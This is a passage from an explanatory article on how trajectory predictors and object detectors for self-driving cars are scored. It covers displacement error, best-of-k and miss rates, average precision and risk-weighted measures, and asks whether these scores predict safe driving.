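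Testers also report a **miss rate**, the share of road users for whom no guess ends within a set distance of the record, usually 2 m. Guess A on its own would count as a hit, although its error of 1.6 m is large on a road. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane would be 0.75 m over the line if it were moved 1.6 m to the side.

The limit varies by dataset. According to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026), Argoverse 2 uses a circle with a 2 m radius around the recorded endpoint, while Waymo's dataset uses a rectangle aligned with the road user's direction of travel and sized according to their speed. The same path can therefore be a hit under one rule and a miss under the other.

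### A metre into the lane and a metre onto the pavement

Suppose a pedestrian walks along the kerb. One predictor puts her 1 m into the lane and another puts her 1 m onto the pavement. Both predictions have a displacement error of 1 m, but the first may make the car brake unnecessarily, while the second probably has no effect. If she steps 1 m into the lane when the predicted path kept her on the kerb, the error is also 1 m, but the car may brake too late.

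Testers can take direction into account by turning the paths into labels. For each pedestrian, they record whether she entered the car's lane and whether the software predicted that she would. This gives a confusion matrix with "enters the lane" as the positive class, so a pedestrian who enters the lane when the software predicted she wouldn't is a miss.

Chen and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their lane changes. None of the test cases had ended in a crash, so they counted a "false crash" whenever a predicted path ran into the recorded path of another vehicle. Over five seconds, an early version of their model had a slightly lower final error than the best existing model, 2.15 m against 2.20 m, but it produced false crashes in 5.1% of cases against 3.1%. Part of this difference arose because the early version made 20 guesses per case, any of which could count as a crash, while the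 existing model made one. The finished version also made 20 guesses, and its rate was 1.9%. The test could not measure how often the models missed real crashes, because the data contained none.

### How best-of-k rewards lucky guesses

A predictor can lower its best-of-k error by making more guesses. If each guess has an independent 10% chance of ending within 2 m of the recorded endpoint, six guesses include at least one hit 47% of the time, and 20 guesses do so 88% of the time. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review, warns that best-of-k errors become more biased as k grows and can be deceptively low.

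A self-driving car can't benefit from the most accurate guess because nobody knows which guess that is until the road user has moved. Suppose five of six guesses have an oncoming car swerving into the self-driving car's lane, the sixth has it continuing straight, and it continues straight. The best-of-6 error is close to zero, but a cautious planner would have made the self-driving car brake hard. Chen and colleagues gave this as their reason for reporting the average error over 20 guesses instead of the minimum.

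Best-of-k can also reward a predictor for leaving out a rare manoeuvre. Suppose 99 in 100 cars at a junction go straight on, but their speeds vary, so they end up anywhere along a 12 m stretch of road. The other car turns, and ends about 20 m from the nearest point of that stretch. A predictor has six guesses to place:

| | All six on the straight road | Three on the straight road, three on the turn |
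|---|---|---|
| Average final error if the car goes straight | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| Average final error if it turns | 20 m | 1.0 m |
| Best-of-6 final error over all cars | 0.70 m | 1.0 m |
| Miss rate (2 m) | 1% | 0% |

The first predictor has the lower best-of-6 error even though it never predicts a turn, which may be the manoeuvre the planner most needs to know about. The second predictor has the lower miss rate.

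Knoche and colleagues found that this conflict shapes how researchers build their models. The main score on Argoverse 2 is based on final error, so teams competing there tend to train for one very close guess and get tightly clustered paths. Waymo's main score rewards coverage, so teams competing on its dataset often generate 64 candidates and discard those that lie close to another. Some researchers train a separate model for each score. DONUT, a leading model on Argoverse 2, did extremely poorly on Waymo's main score with its original training method.

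They propose training the model to output a probability distribution over future positions, then choosing the six guesses to suit each score. They report that, with this change, DONUT achieved the best results on all of Waymo's measures. The approach makes it easier to tell whether one model predicts better than another or only selects its guesses better. But the published scores are still best-of-k errors and miss rates, so they have the same limitations.

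### One recorded future

Best-of-k errors became popular because a recording contains only one of the paths a road user might have taken. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car approaching a junction in a lane marked for both straight on and left. If the car goes straight, a predicted left turn counts as a large error, however reasonable it was.

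Suppose half the cars in that lane go straight and half turn left, and the two routes end 20 m apart. A predictor that outputs a single path has an average final error of 10 m whether it always predicts straight on or always predicts left. A prediction halfway between the two endpoints is also 10 m off every time. Final displacement error therefore gives the same score to two sensible predictions and to one whose path might cross a traffic island.

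With two guesses, a predictor can cover both routes and get a best-of-2 error near zero. Averaging the error over the guesses, as Chen and colleagues did, removes this advantage. But if 60% of cars go straight, a predictor that always guesses "straight" has an average final error of 8 m, while one that guesses each route as often as drivers take it has an average of 9.6 m, although it describes the traffic correctly.

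A better option is to score the probabilities. The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability (for exact positions, the probability density) that the predictor assigned to what happened, and lower is better. When drivers take the two routes equally often, a predictor that gives each route 50% scores 0.69 per car. One that gives 99% to straight on scores 0.01 when the car goes straight on and 4.6 when it doesn't, an average of 2.3. The two predictors would still have the same best-of-2 error if they drew the same two paths.

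Argoverse 2's main score is a partial remedy that adds (1 − p)² to the best-of-k final error, where p is the predictor's confidence in the closest guess. The penalty averages 0.25 for the first predictor and 0.49 for the second. However, the penalty is a unitless number added to a distance in metres, so being confidently wrong can never add more than the equivalent of one metre of error.

### Whether lower error means better driving

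Other drivers in a recording can't react to the car under test, whereas on a real road, a predictor that makes its car brake early will change what the driver behind does next. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Tran, Wu and colleagues investigated how much this matters. They measured the errors of eight predictors on a fixed dataset, then used each one to inform a simulated car's planner in traffic that responded to the car. The predictors ranged from a rule that everyone keeps a constant velocity to neural networks that use maps. They used two planners, a simple one and a more sophisticated one that allows for uncertainty.

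The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness. The sophisticated planner rarely caused collisions, so the researchers measured safety by counting how often the car came within 1 m of another road user.

Average displacement error on the fixed dataset had no significant correlation with the driving score. With the sophisticated planner, higher error tended to go with better driving, though the researchers rejected this as having no realistic basis. Error measured during the simulated drives correlated much better with the driving score. If the published differences are measured from a perfect correlation of −1, the correlation with the simple planner was about 0 on the fixed dataset and −0.77 in simulation. With the sophisticated planner, it was +0.65 on the fixed dataset and −0.51 in simulation. These figures come from only eight predictors, but they suggest that much of the problem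 is the fixed recording rather than the use of distance.

Computing time also affected the results. When the simulation ran in real time, the constant-velocity rule, which takes 0.001 seconds, had the best driving score with the sophisticated planner, 0.753. A neural network that takes 0.024 seconds scored 0.616. With 30 times as long to compute, the two were almost level, at 0.761 and 0.753. Displacement error doesn't include computing time.

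Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, ran a larger test with 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. They reported results for one planner combined with each of three learned predictors: MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer. For each predictor, they calculated the correlation across scenarios between its error and the car's driving score. They multiplied the errors by −1, so a useful error measure should correlate positively with overall driving and negatively with the collision measure.

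| | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated average displacement error and overall driving | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Negated average displacement error and collisions | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Spread of the guesses and overall driving | −0.59 | 0.61 | −0.59 |
| Da and colleagues' combined score and overall driving | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Da and colleagues' combined score and collisions | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.11 |

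Lower error was associated with worse driving for all three predictors, but error had almost no relationship with collisions. Best-of-k errors gave similar results. The sample is large enough that the overall correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak. Error accounts for at most 16% of the variation in the driving score.

The negative correlation may come from differences between scenarios, so it doesn't show that accurate predictions make a car drive badly. Da and colleagues compared scenarios, whereas Tran and colleagues compared predictors. In a traffic jam, the surrounding cars barely move, so their paths are easy to predict, while the self-driving car makes slow progress and brakes often. This alone could produce a negative correlation. It would also fit Da and colleagues' finding that lower error went with less efficient and jerkier driving, though they didn't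 test this explanation. A developer choosing between predictors needs to know which one leads to better driving in the same scenarios, which these correlations don't show.

Da and colleagues' own score combines error with the spread of the guesses, which they measure by the area the guesses cover. A neural network estimates the probability that a scene is critical, as a busy junction might be. As this probability rises, the score gives more weight to spread and less to error. This is sensible because a planner at a junction has to account for everything a neighbouring car might do.

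The evidence for the score is less convincing. The score accounts for at most 7% of the variation in driving, and the researchers call the correlation "only moderate". For MTR and Wayformer, error and spread both have the wrong sign when used separately, so the positive result must come from how the network changes the weights between scenes. The score may therefore partly reflect which scene the car was in rather than how good the predictions were. A predictor could also raise its score at a junction by spreading out its predicted paths, even if they were implausible. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to the distance a vehicle could travel at the speed limit, but that would still allow many implausible paths.

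The researchers had an interest in showing that their measure beats the existing ones, and a different planner might give different correlations. Tran and colleagues, for example, found that considering several guesses instead of one improved the correlation with driving performance by 0.70 for the simple planner and 0.45 for the sophisticated one. Both groups still concluded that displacement error on recorded traffic is a poor guide to how well a car will drive.

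### Counting the large errors

A low average can hide rare large errors in predicted paths, just as it can for single positions, so some researchers also report large errors separately. *GContextFormer* (2025) gives miss rates at 2 m and 3 m, along with the mean final error of the worst 20% of cases. Even this mean can hide a rare large error. In a test with 1,000 cases, it covers 200, so one additional error of 10 m would raise it by only about 0.05 m.

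*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) measured how often the prediction error exceeded 1 m and by how much. The study used drone recordings of pedestrians at one junction in Aachen, Germany. Its models observed 1.6 seconds of walking and predicted the next 2.4 seconds. The test set had 59,095 of these 4-second windows.

The study compared a standard neural network with one trained to give more weight to large errors, by multiplying the squared error by 1.2 when a coordinate was off by more than 1 m. A third version also received two more inputs, the time to collision with nearby vehicles and whether the pedestrian was in a crossing area.

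| | Mean average error | Mean final error | Windows with average error over 1 m | Windows with final error over 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.210 m | 0.550 m | 247 | 7,521 |
| More weight on large errors | 0.190 m | 0.503 m | 161 | 6,033 |
| The same, with vehicle and crossing data | 0.184 m | 0.491 m | 107 | 5,655 |

The new training method reduced the mean average error by 10% and the number of windows with an average error above 1 m by 35%. A team that looked only at the means might have dismissed the change as minor.

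The count depends heavily on which error testers use. For the third version, the average error exceeded 1 m in only 0.2% of windows, because the average includes the first steps, which are easy to predict. The final error exceeded 1 m in 9.6% of windows, although its mean was under half a metre.

Large errors became less common but not much smaller. Among windows with a final error above 1 m, the average error was 1.58 m for the second version and 1.54 m for the third.

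The sample is also smaller than it looks because the windows overlap, starting only 0.2 seconds apart. The test set comes from a fifth of the junction's pedestrian tracks, or at most about 420 people. That is roughly 140 windows per person, so a few pedestrians could account for all 107 windows in the table's last row. The paper mentions no separate validation set, so the researchers may have chosen the training weights on the test data, which would somewhat exaggerate the improvement.

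Avineri and colleagues describe the 1 m limit as a practical tolerance chosen for the study, not a standardized safety boundary. They also say that the results are not evidence of fewer crashes. A team could give the limit a clearer meaning by basing it on its own car, for example on the gap its planner leaves when passing a pedestrian. If that gap is 1.5 m, a sideways error of more than 1.5 m towards the car could lead to a collision, while an error along the pavement might not matter.

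### The case for keeping displacement error

Displacement error is easy to calculate because it requires only the predicted and recorded positions. A driving test needs a simulator, a planner and a realistic model of how other road users react. Tran and colleagues had to leave two of their ten predictors out of the driving tests because those two ran too slowly.

Distance error is easy to reproduce. Two teams that agree on the data, the time horizon and how to choose the closest predicted path will calculate the same error from the same paths. A driving score is harder to reproduce because it can change with the planner, the simulator, and the weights given to safety, speed and comfort.

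Displacement error may be all that testers need in simple traffic. Da and colleagues say that error measures are often sufficient where vehicles interact little, as on a highway, and their own score relies mostly on displacement error in such scenes. A car that stays in its lane at a steady speed has few plausible futures and gives its neighbours little to react to, so scoring against a single recorded future is much less of a problem.

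Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) note in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that researchers designed the existing benchmarks to speed up progress, and that results on them have improved rapidly. They criticize the benchmarks for testing prediction in isolation, usually with perfect input data, so a better score may not improve the performance of the whole car. In use, the predictor receives positions from the car's own sensors, and those positions can be wrong or missing.

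Developers can also use displacement error to check whether a predictor still works in a new place. Chen and colleagues trained their model on recordings from one road in Nanjing and then tested it in Chongqing. The model's average error over five seconds rose from 0.71 to 0.78 m, while that of the best existing model rose from 0.80 to 0.97 m. Developers can run this check on a few hours of drone footage before any car uses the predictor there.

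## Scoring object detectors, where distance decides what counts as a hit

An object detector returns both labels and positions, so testers have to measure distances before they can count hits and misses.

### From boxes to counts

For every camera image or lidar scan (lidar measures distances with laser pulses), the detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Testers usually score the list in three steps:

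1. They discard every box whose confidence is below a threshold.
2. They pair each remaining box with a reference object of the same class, if one is close enough. An object can usually have only one box.
3. They count each pair as a hit, each leftover box as a false detection and each leftover object as a miss.

Most of the disagreement is about how close a detector's box must be to the object to count as a hit. One common measure is the **centre distance**, the Euclidean distance on the ground between the centre of the box and the centre of the object. Suppose a detector places a car 1.8 m from its true position. With a limit of 2 m, that is one hit, but with a limit of 1 m it is two errors, because the box counts as a false detection and the car as a miss.

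The other common measure is overlap, or **intersection over union** (IoU):

IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them

For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, a box of the right size that is 1 m too far forward has an IoU of 6.3 / 9.9 = 0.64. If the box is instead 1 m too far to the side, the IoU is 3.6 / 12.6 = 0.29. In both cases, the centre of the box is 1 m from the centre of the car. KITTI, a driving dataset, requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, so neither box would count as a hit there, but the first would count if the limit were 0.5.

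Small position errors reduce overlap sharply when the object is small. If a box 0.5 m wide is 0.5 m to one side of a pedestrian, the IoU is zero. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the creators of nuScenes preferred centre distance for this reason. But centre distance doesn't depend on size or orientation, so a box lying across the road can count as a hit on a car driving along it.

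### Why detectors have no false positive rate

Testers have to count the negative cases to calculate a false positive rate. For a detector, these would include all the boxes it rightly didn't draw. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) point out in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* that any image contains infinitely many such boxes.

If testers divided the road into squares and counted the empty ones, the false positive rate would depend on the size of the squares. A 50 m by 50 m area has 2,500 squares with sides of 1 m, or 10,000 with sides of 0.5 m. With the same few false detections, the false positive rate would be about a quarter as high on the finer grid.

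Without true negatives, testers can't calculate specificity, accuracy, the Matthews coefficient or kappa, or draw an ROC curve. They can still calculate precision, recall and F1, which use only the other three counts. They can also report false detections per image or per hour of driving. The hourly figure is easier to relate to the car's behaviour, since a false detection in the car's path may cause it to brake unnecessarily.

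### Average precision and the nuScenes rule

Detection benchmarks mostly rank systems by **average precision** (AP), which summarizes the precision-recall curve. Testers lower the confidence threshold step by step and calculate

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at step n. Each increase in recall is multiplied by the precision at that point. Suppose a scene contains four cars and the detector returns five boxes. With a limit of 2 m, the results are:

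| Confidence of the box | Distance to the nearest car | Result | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3 m | Hit | 25% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 0.8 m | Hit | 50% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 15 m | False detection | 50% | 67% |
| 0.60 | 1.8 m | Hit | 75% | 75% |
| 0.40 | 20 m | False detection | 75% | 60% |

AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The fourth car adds nothing because the detector never finds it.

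In nuScenes, testers calculate AP with distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. In the example, the four APs are 0.25, 0.50, 0.69 and 0.69, which average 0.53. (The actual rule also leaves out the parts of the curve where recall or precision is below 10%.) Averaging over all object classes then gives the **mean average precision** (mAP).

The benchmark's main score is the nuScenes Detection Score. Half of it is mAP, and the other half depends on how accurately the detector estimated the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the objects it correctly detected.

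The choice of distance limit can make two detectors look very different or nearly the same. Ceccarelli and Montecchi ran nine detectors on the nuScenes validation set and scored how well they detected cars. The table shows the AP of one camera-only detector and of the best detector that uses lidar.

| Limit | Camera detector (FCOS) | Lidar detector (REG1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.12 | 0.72 |
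| 1 m | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 2 m | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 4 m | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The camera detector evidently finds most of the cars but locates them poorly, probably because it has to infer distance from a flat image. With a 4 m limit, this hardly affects its score. But a traffic lane is about 3.5 m wide, so a detector can place a car in the wrong lane and still score a hit.

### Other choices that change the counts

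The distance limit is one of many rules that testers must set. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists the others, from the area the reference sensors cover to how testers align the clocks of two recordings. The table gives some cases based on this list.

| Case | Result under one rule | Result under another |
|---|---|---|
| The detector boxes only the rear 4 m of a 12 m truck | Centre distance up to 2 m: a miss and a false detection | Distance between rear ends: a hit |
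| It draws two boxes around one pedestrian | One box per object: a hit and a false detection | Several boxes allowed: no error |
| It doesn't report a cyclist hidden behind a truck | Hidden objects count: a miss | Hidden objects excluded: no error |
| It labels a cyclist "pedestrian" | Classes must match: a miss and a false detection | Position only: a hit |
| It loses a car for a single image | Every image counts: a miss | Short gaps allowed: no error |
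| A pedestrian is just inside the test area, the box just outside | Strict boundary: a miss | Flexible boundary: a hit |

In the truck example, the matching rule works against its purpose. The car behind mainly needs the position of the truck's rear end, which the detector got right. But the centres are 4 m apart and the IoU is 0.33, so the box fails both a 2 m limit and an IoU limit of 0.5. Hoss warns against simply loosening the limits, because testers would then pair boxes with unrelated objects.

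Computing time can also turn hits into misses. If two cars approach each other at 50 km/h each, the gap between them shrinks by 2.8 m in a tenth of a second. If a detector takes that long, its box will show the oncoming car 2.8 m too far away by the time the planner receives it. Testers miss this error if they compare the box with the car's position at the time of the scan, as they do in the nuScenes tracking task, which scores how well a system follows objects over time.

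The same task leaves out any object that no lidar or radar beam touched, so a system can't lose points for missing people whom those sensors failed to register. It also leaves out objects beyond a maximum range of 40 to 50 m, depending on the class. These rules are reasonable for a leaderboard, where every system is scored the same way, but a recall of 95% in a safety argument means little unless the reader can look them up. When Hoss applied his checklist to one of his own earlier tests, he found that he had left several such rules out of the publication.

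### Near and distant objects count the same

A detector's recall falls by the same amount whether it misses a car 5 m ahead or one parked 45 m away, though the nuScenes benchmark ignores objects beyond 50 m. AP also doesn't account for a vehicle's direction of travel. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give the example of one vehicle heading straight for the detector's car and another driving away faster than the car can follow, where only the first matters for safety.

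Few objects in a typical driving recording are dangerous. *Risk Ranked Recall* (Bansal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) examined 24 sequences from Waymo's dataset with 27,973 labelled objects. By the paper's definition, only 952 of these, or 3.4%, could have collided with the car before it had time to stop. A detector that missed only these 952 objects would still have a recall of 96.6%.

A detector is more likely to miss distant objects than near ones because distant objects look smaller. Ordinary recall is therefore often lower than recall on dangerous objects. But ordinary recall can improve when a detector finds more of the parked cars far away, even if the detector gets slightly worse at finding pedestrians in front of the bumper.

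### Measuring recall by risk

Bansal and colleagues' remedy is to sort the reference objects into three ranks and report recall for each one:

- **Imminent collision:** the object and the car will collide if both keep their speed and direction.
- **Potential collision:** they could collide if either or both braked, accelerated or steered as hard as possible.
- **No collision:** all other objects.

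The analysis covers only the time the car needs to stop, which depends on its speed v, its maximum braking a and its computing delay t_c:

time to stop = (v + a × t_c) / a + t_c

Bansal and colleagues assume a maximum acceleration, a, of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 s. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h then takes 1.3 s to stop. To find potential collisions, they draw a circle around the place each vehicle would reach after t seconds at constant velocity. The circle's radius is ½at², the furthest the vehicle could deviate from that place in that time. If the circles come close enough for the vehicles to touch, they count the object as a potential collision.

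After 1.3 s, each circle has a radius of 6.4 m. A car 5 m ahead is a potential collision, but one parked 60 m ahead is not. At 50 km/h, however, stopping takes 2.05 s and the parked car just comes within reach, because in the worst case it suddenly pulls out towards the test car.

The matching rule also differs in that an object counts as found if the predicted box covers at least 80% of it, whatever class the detector chose. One large box around two pedestrians would count as finding both. The rule makes sense for avoiding collisions, but a single box around the whole image would give perfect recall in every rank. Bansal and colleagues say testers need to report precision as well.

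In tests on three older camera detectors, reducing the image resolution lowered ordinary recall more than recall on potential collisions, which suggests that a faster, coarser detector may be adequate for emergency braking. However, matching used the 80% coverage rule for the ranks and a strict IoU of 0.8 for ordinary recall, so some of the difference may come from the matching rule rather than the choice of objects.

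None of the 27,973 objects was an imminent collision, so the test could not measure recall for the most dangerous rank. Bansal and colleagues suggest using simulated scenes to fill the gap.

### A single safety score

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a score between 0 and 1 that they first presented at a conference in 2020. It combines a detection score S_D with a tracking score S_T:

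S = w_D × S_D + w_T × S_T

The weights add up to 1. S_D is the average of 1 − (misses + false detections) / reference objects and the average IoU of the hits. Testers reduce the IoU figure if a box covers a nearby object poorly. S_T is similar, but it also penalizes confusing one object with another over time, and it uses distance instead of overlap. An average position error below 0.8 m gets full marks, and one above 2.5 m gets none.

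Testers then multiply both scores by two factors. One depends on how long the detector took to notice an object after it came within a safety distance. This factor is 1 for delays of up to 0.1 s and falls to 0 if the delay reaches the time the car needs to brake.

The other factor depends on the worst possible collision with an object that the detector missed. Testers predict the paths of the car and the object for slightly longer than the braking time. If the object comes within the safety distance, they estimate the speed of impact and look up the likely harm:

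| Likely harm | Factor |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Death | 0 |

Volk and colleagues show the effect with a KITTI scene whose speeds they increased to create a danger of collision. The detector finds five of nine objects and makes no false detections, so precision is 100% and recall is 56%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist in the car's path, so the safety score is 0.

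A detector can also score relatively well despite missing most objects. In a simulated motorway scene, a detector called RRC found 4% of the objects and scored 0.19, while YOLOv3 found 23% and scored 0.14. Volk and colleagues attribute this to RRC finding more of the objects that mattered. On a simulated country road, RRC scored 0.79 with a recall of 14%, mainly because the scene had only two objects and one was too far away to be dangerous.

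The researchers label scores from 0.6 to 0.8 "very good" and those from 0.4 to 0.6 "good, low probability of minor injuries". These labels follow from how they built the score, and nobody has shown that cars whose detectors score 0.5 rarely injure anyone.

### Weighting each object by its criticality

Ceccarelli and Montecchi give every object a weight, which they call its criticality. It depends on three quantities: the object's distance d from the car, the closest distance r at which the two would pass if both kept their velocity, and the time t until they reach that point. Testers choose a maximum for each and calculate

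κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d / D_max)²)

and likewise κ_r from r and R_max, and κ_t from t and T_max. The combined weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

If the object is moving away or has the same velocity as the car, κ_r and κ_t are set to zero. The weight is high if any one of the three values is high, which has some odd results. Suppose the car drives at 10 m/s, and testers use the maxima from one of the paper's examples, 30 m, 20 m and 8 s:

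| Object | κ_d | κ_r | κ_t | Weight κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 5 m ahead at the same speed | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Car parked at the kerb, 45 m ahead and 3 m to the side | 0 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Car parked 45 m behind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model correctly rates the car behind as unimportant, but it gives the parked car ahead slightly more weight than the moving car 5 m away. With maxima of 25 m, 5 m and 2 s, the weights are a more sensible 0.96 and 0.64. Testers should try their settings on a few such cases before using this model.

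The weights replace the simple counts in precision and recall:

weighted precision = Σ κ of hits / (Σ κ′ of hits + Σ κ′ of false detections)

weighted recall = Σ κ′ of hits / (Σ κ of hits + Σ κ of misses)

Here κ comes from the reference position and velocity, and κ′ from the detector's own estimates. Both measures are capped at 1. Because weighted recall mixes the two kinds of weight, overestimating the danger of one object can offset missing another. Suppose two cars each have a weight of 0.5, and the detector misses one and gives the other a weight of 1. Weighted recall is then 1 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 100%, although the detector missed half the danger. However, the overestimate lowers weighted precision to 50%.

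Ceccarelli and Montecchi calculated an AP from these weighted measures for 1,500 combinations of the three maxima. With a distance limit of 0.5 m, the order of the nine detectors differed from the ordinary AP ranking in 567 of the combinations. With a limit of 4 m, it differed in 1,425.

These numbers make the change look bigger than it is, because the table shows the four best detectors at a limit of 2 m for one of the combinations that changed the ranking most.

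| Detector | Ordinary AP | Criticality-weighted AP |
|---|---|---|
| REG1.6 | 0.874 (1st) | 0.8837 (4th) |
| SSNREG | 0.872 (2nd) | 0.8912 (1st) |
| REG400 | 0.870 (3rd) | 0.8839 (2nd) |
| REGSEC | 0.863 (4th) | 0.8838 (3rd) |

REG1.6 drops from first to fourth, but only 0.0002 separates second place from fourth, and a slightly different set of recordings could easily reverse that order. SSNREG's lead of 0.0075 is more substantial, so a team choosing between SSNREG and REG1.6 might reasonably prefer SSNREG. The two camera detectors remain well behind under both measures.

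### Penalizing boxes that are too far away

The measures so far mostly concern which objects a detector misses. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, look at the boxes that count as hits. Centre distance is the same whether a detector places a truck 1 m too close or 1 m too far away, but the first error may make the car brake early and the second may make it brake late.

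Their score, called USC, needs only the predicted box, the reference box and the position of the car. It is the product of two numbers:

- **Coverage** is the share of the reference box that the predicted box covers as seen from the car.
- **Distance ratio** compares three points on the side facing the car: the nearest point and the visible left and right corners. For each, testers divide the reference distance by the predicted distance and cap the result at 1. They then take the geometric mean. (The printed formula has "max" where the explanation requires "min".)

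Suppose the rear of a truck is 10 m straight ahead, and one detector puts it at 9 m and another at 11 m, both with the correct size. The nearer box covers the truck completely and scores 1. The farther box looks smaller, so it covers about 83% of the truck, and its distance ratio is 0.91. Its score is 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.75.

A box that is much too close also scores 1, and the score leaves out objects without a matching box. Liao and colleagues therefore average this score with the nuScenes Detection Score, which penalizes misses and false detections. They call the result NDS-USC.

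In a 2024 study, the team compared four scores with the collision rate of a simulated car. The correlations, without their signs, were:

| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.70 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.81 |
| USC, averaged over classes | 0.81 |
| NDS-USC | 0.93 |

The combined score did best, while USC alone was no better than the standard nuScenes score, so the two probably capture different errors. The 2026 paper doesn't give the number of detectors behind these correlations, so it is hard to judge whether the gap between 0.81 and 0.93 could be due to chance. The team that tested the score also designed it.

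Liao and colleagues also use a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. At a junction near Munich, adding roadside lidar to the car's own lidar raised mAP from 57.0% to 67.5% with ordinary IoU, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% with the weighted version. The roadside sensors helped the system find objects, but the weighted version revealed that it tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

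### Whether detection scores predict driving

Schreier and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of how well detection scores predict driving performance. They trained eight kinds of lidar detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours, which gave them 16 detectors. They then used each detector in the same simulated car, with the same planner, on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic. They compared the detection scores with the number of collisions and with a driving score that combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

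| Detection score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score (1 m limit) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision (IoU of 0.7) | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision, adjusted for orientation | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Change in the endpoint of the planned path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The table omits the signs. The two path measures compare what the planner would do given the detected objects with what it would do given the reference objects. They predicted driving less well than ordinary AP, even though they take the planner into account.

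Weighting AP by the inverse of each object's distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cars that drive defensively, which hit fewer things but complete less of the route. For a safety case, the correlation with collisions matters more, so the 0.96 result is the study's best evidence for giving near objects more weight.

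With only 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, so the order of the scores in the table is uncertain. Including half-trained detectors also widens the range of quality, which tends to raise correlations. The scores would probably be less informative among the few best detectors, which are the ones developers have to choose between.

The correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 may also not apply to scores from a public benchmark, because Schreier and colleagues calculated the detection scores from the simulated drives, not from a separate dataset. The path errors that Tran and colleagues studied correlated with driving when measured in simulated drives, but not on a fixed dataset, and the same could be true of detection. Detection scores are still appealing for their speed. Calculating them took about four minutes per detector, while driving all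 the routes took three days.

Liao and colleagues retrained SparseDrive, a neural network that detects objects and plans the car's path, with an added penalty for boxes placed too far away. Over ten training runs, the average nuScenes Detection Score fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, but the collision rate of the planned paths also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%. A team that selected models by the standard score would have rejected this change. However, the researchers tested the paths on recorded traffic, where other drivers can't react.

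The same paper gives a poorly supported estimate of how many accidents roadside sensors would prevent. It assumes a correlation of −0.8 between detection and collisions, and converts a 7.5 percentage point improvement in detection into a drop from 5.5 to 2.7 collisions a year at one junction. The calculation treats random variation in yearly collision counts as something better detection could remove. The same formula would predict no collisions at a junction that currently has 1.44 a year. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

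### When two safety measures disagree

In 2020, Philion and colleagues proposed another measure based on the planner, the **planning KL divergence**. A neural network predicts where the car will go, as a probability distribution over future positions, once from the reference objects and once from the detected ones. KL divergence measures how much the second distribution differs from the first:

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

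Here p is the probability of a position given the reference objects, and q is its probability given the detected ones. If the errors don't affect the plan, the result is 0.

Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared this measure with the criticality model that two of them had designed. They took one detector's output on randomly selected nuScenes scenes and made two altered versions. In one they deleted up to three correctly detected cars near the test car, and in the other they added up to three that didn't exist. They combined the model's weighted precision and recall into an F1 score. The table shows how well the two measures agreed on which scenes the detector handled best, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

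| | All scenes | At most 8 cars | At most 4 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered output (894 scenes) | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Cars deleted (739 scenes) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| False cars added (923 scenes) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The planning measure and the criticality model agreed weakly except in simple scenes with deleted cars. The planning measure was more sensitive to false cars, and the criticality model was more sensitive to missing ones.

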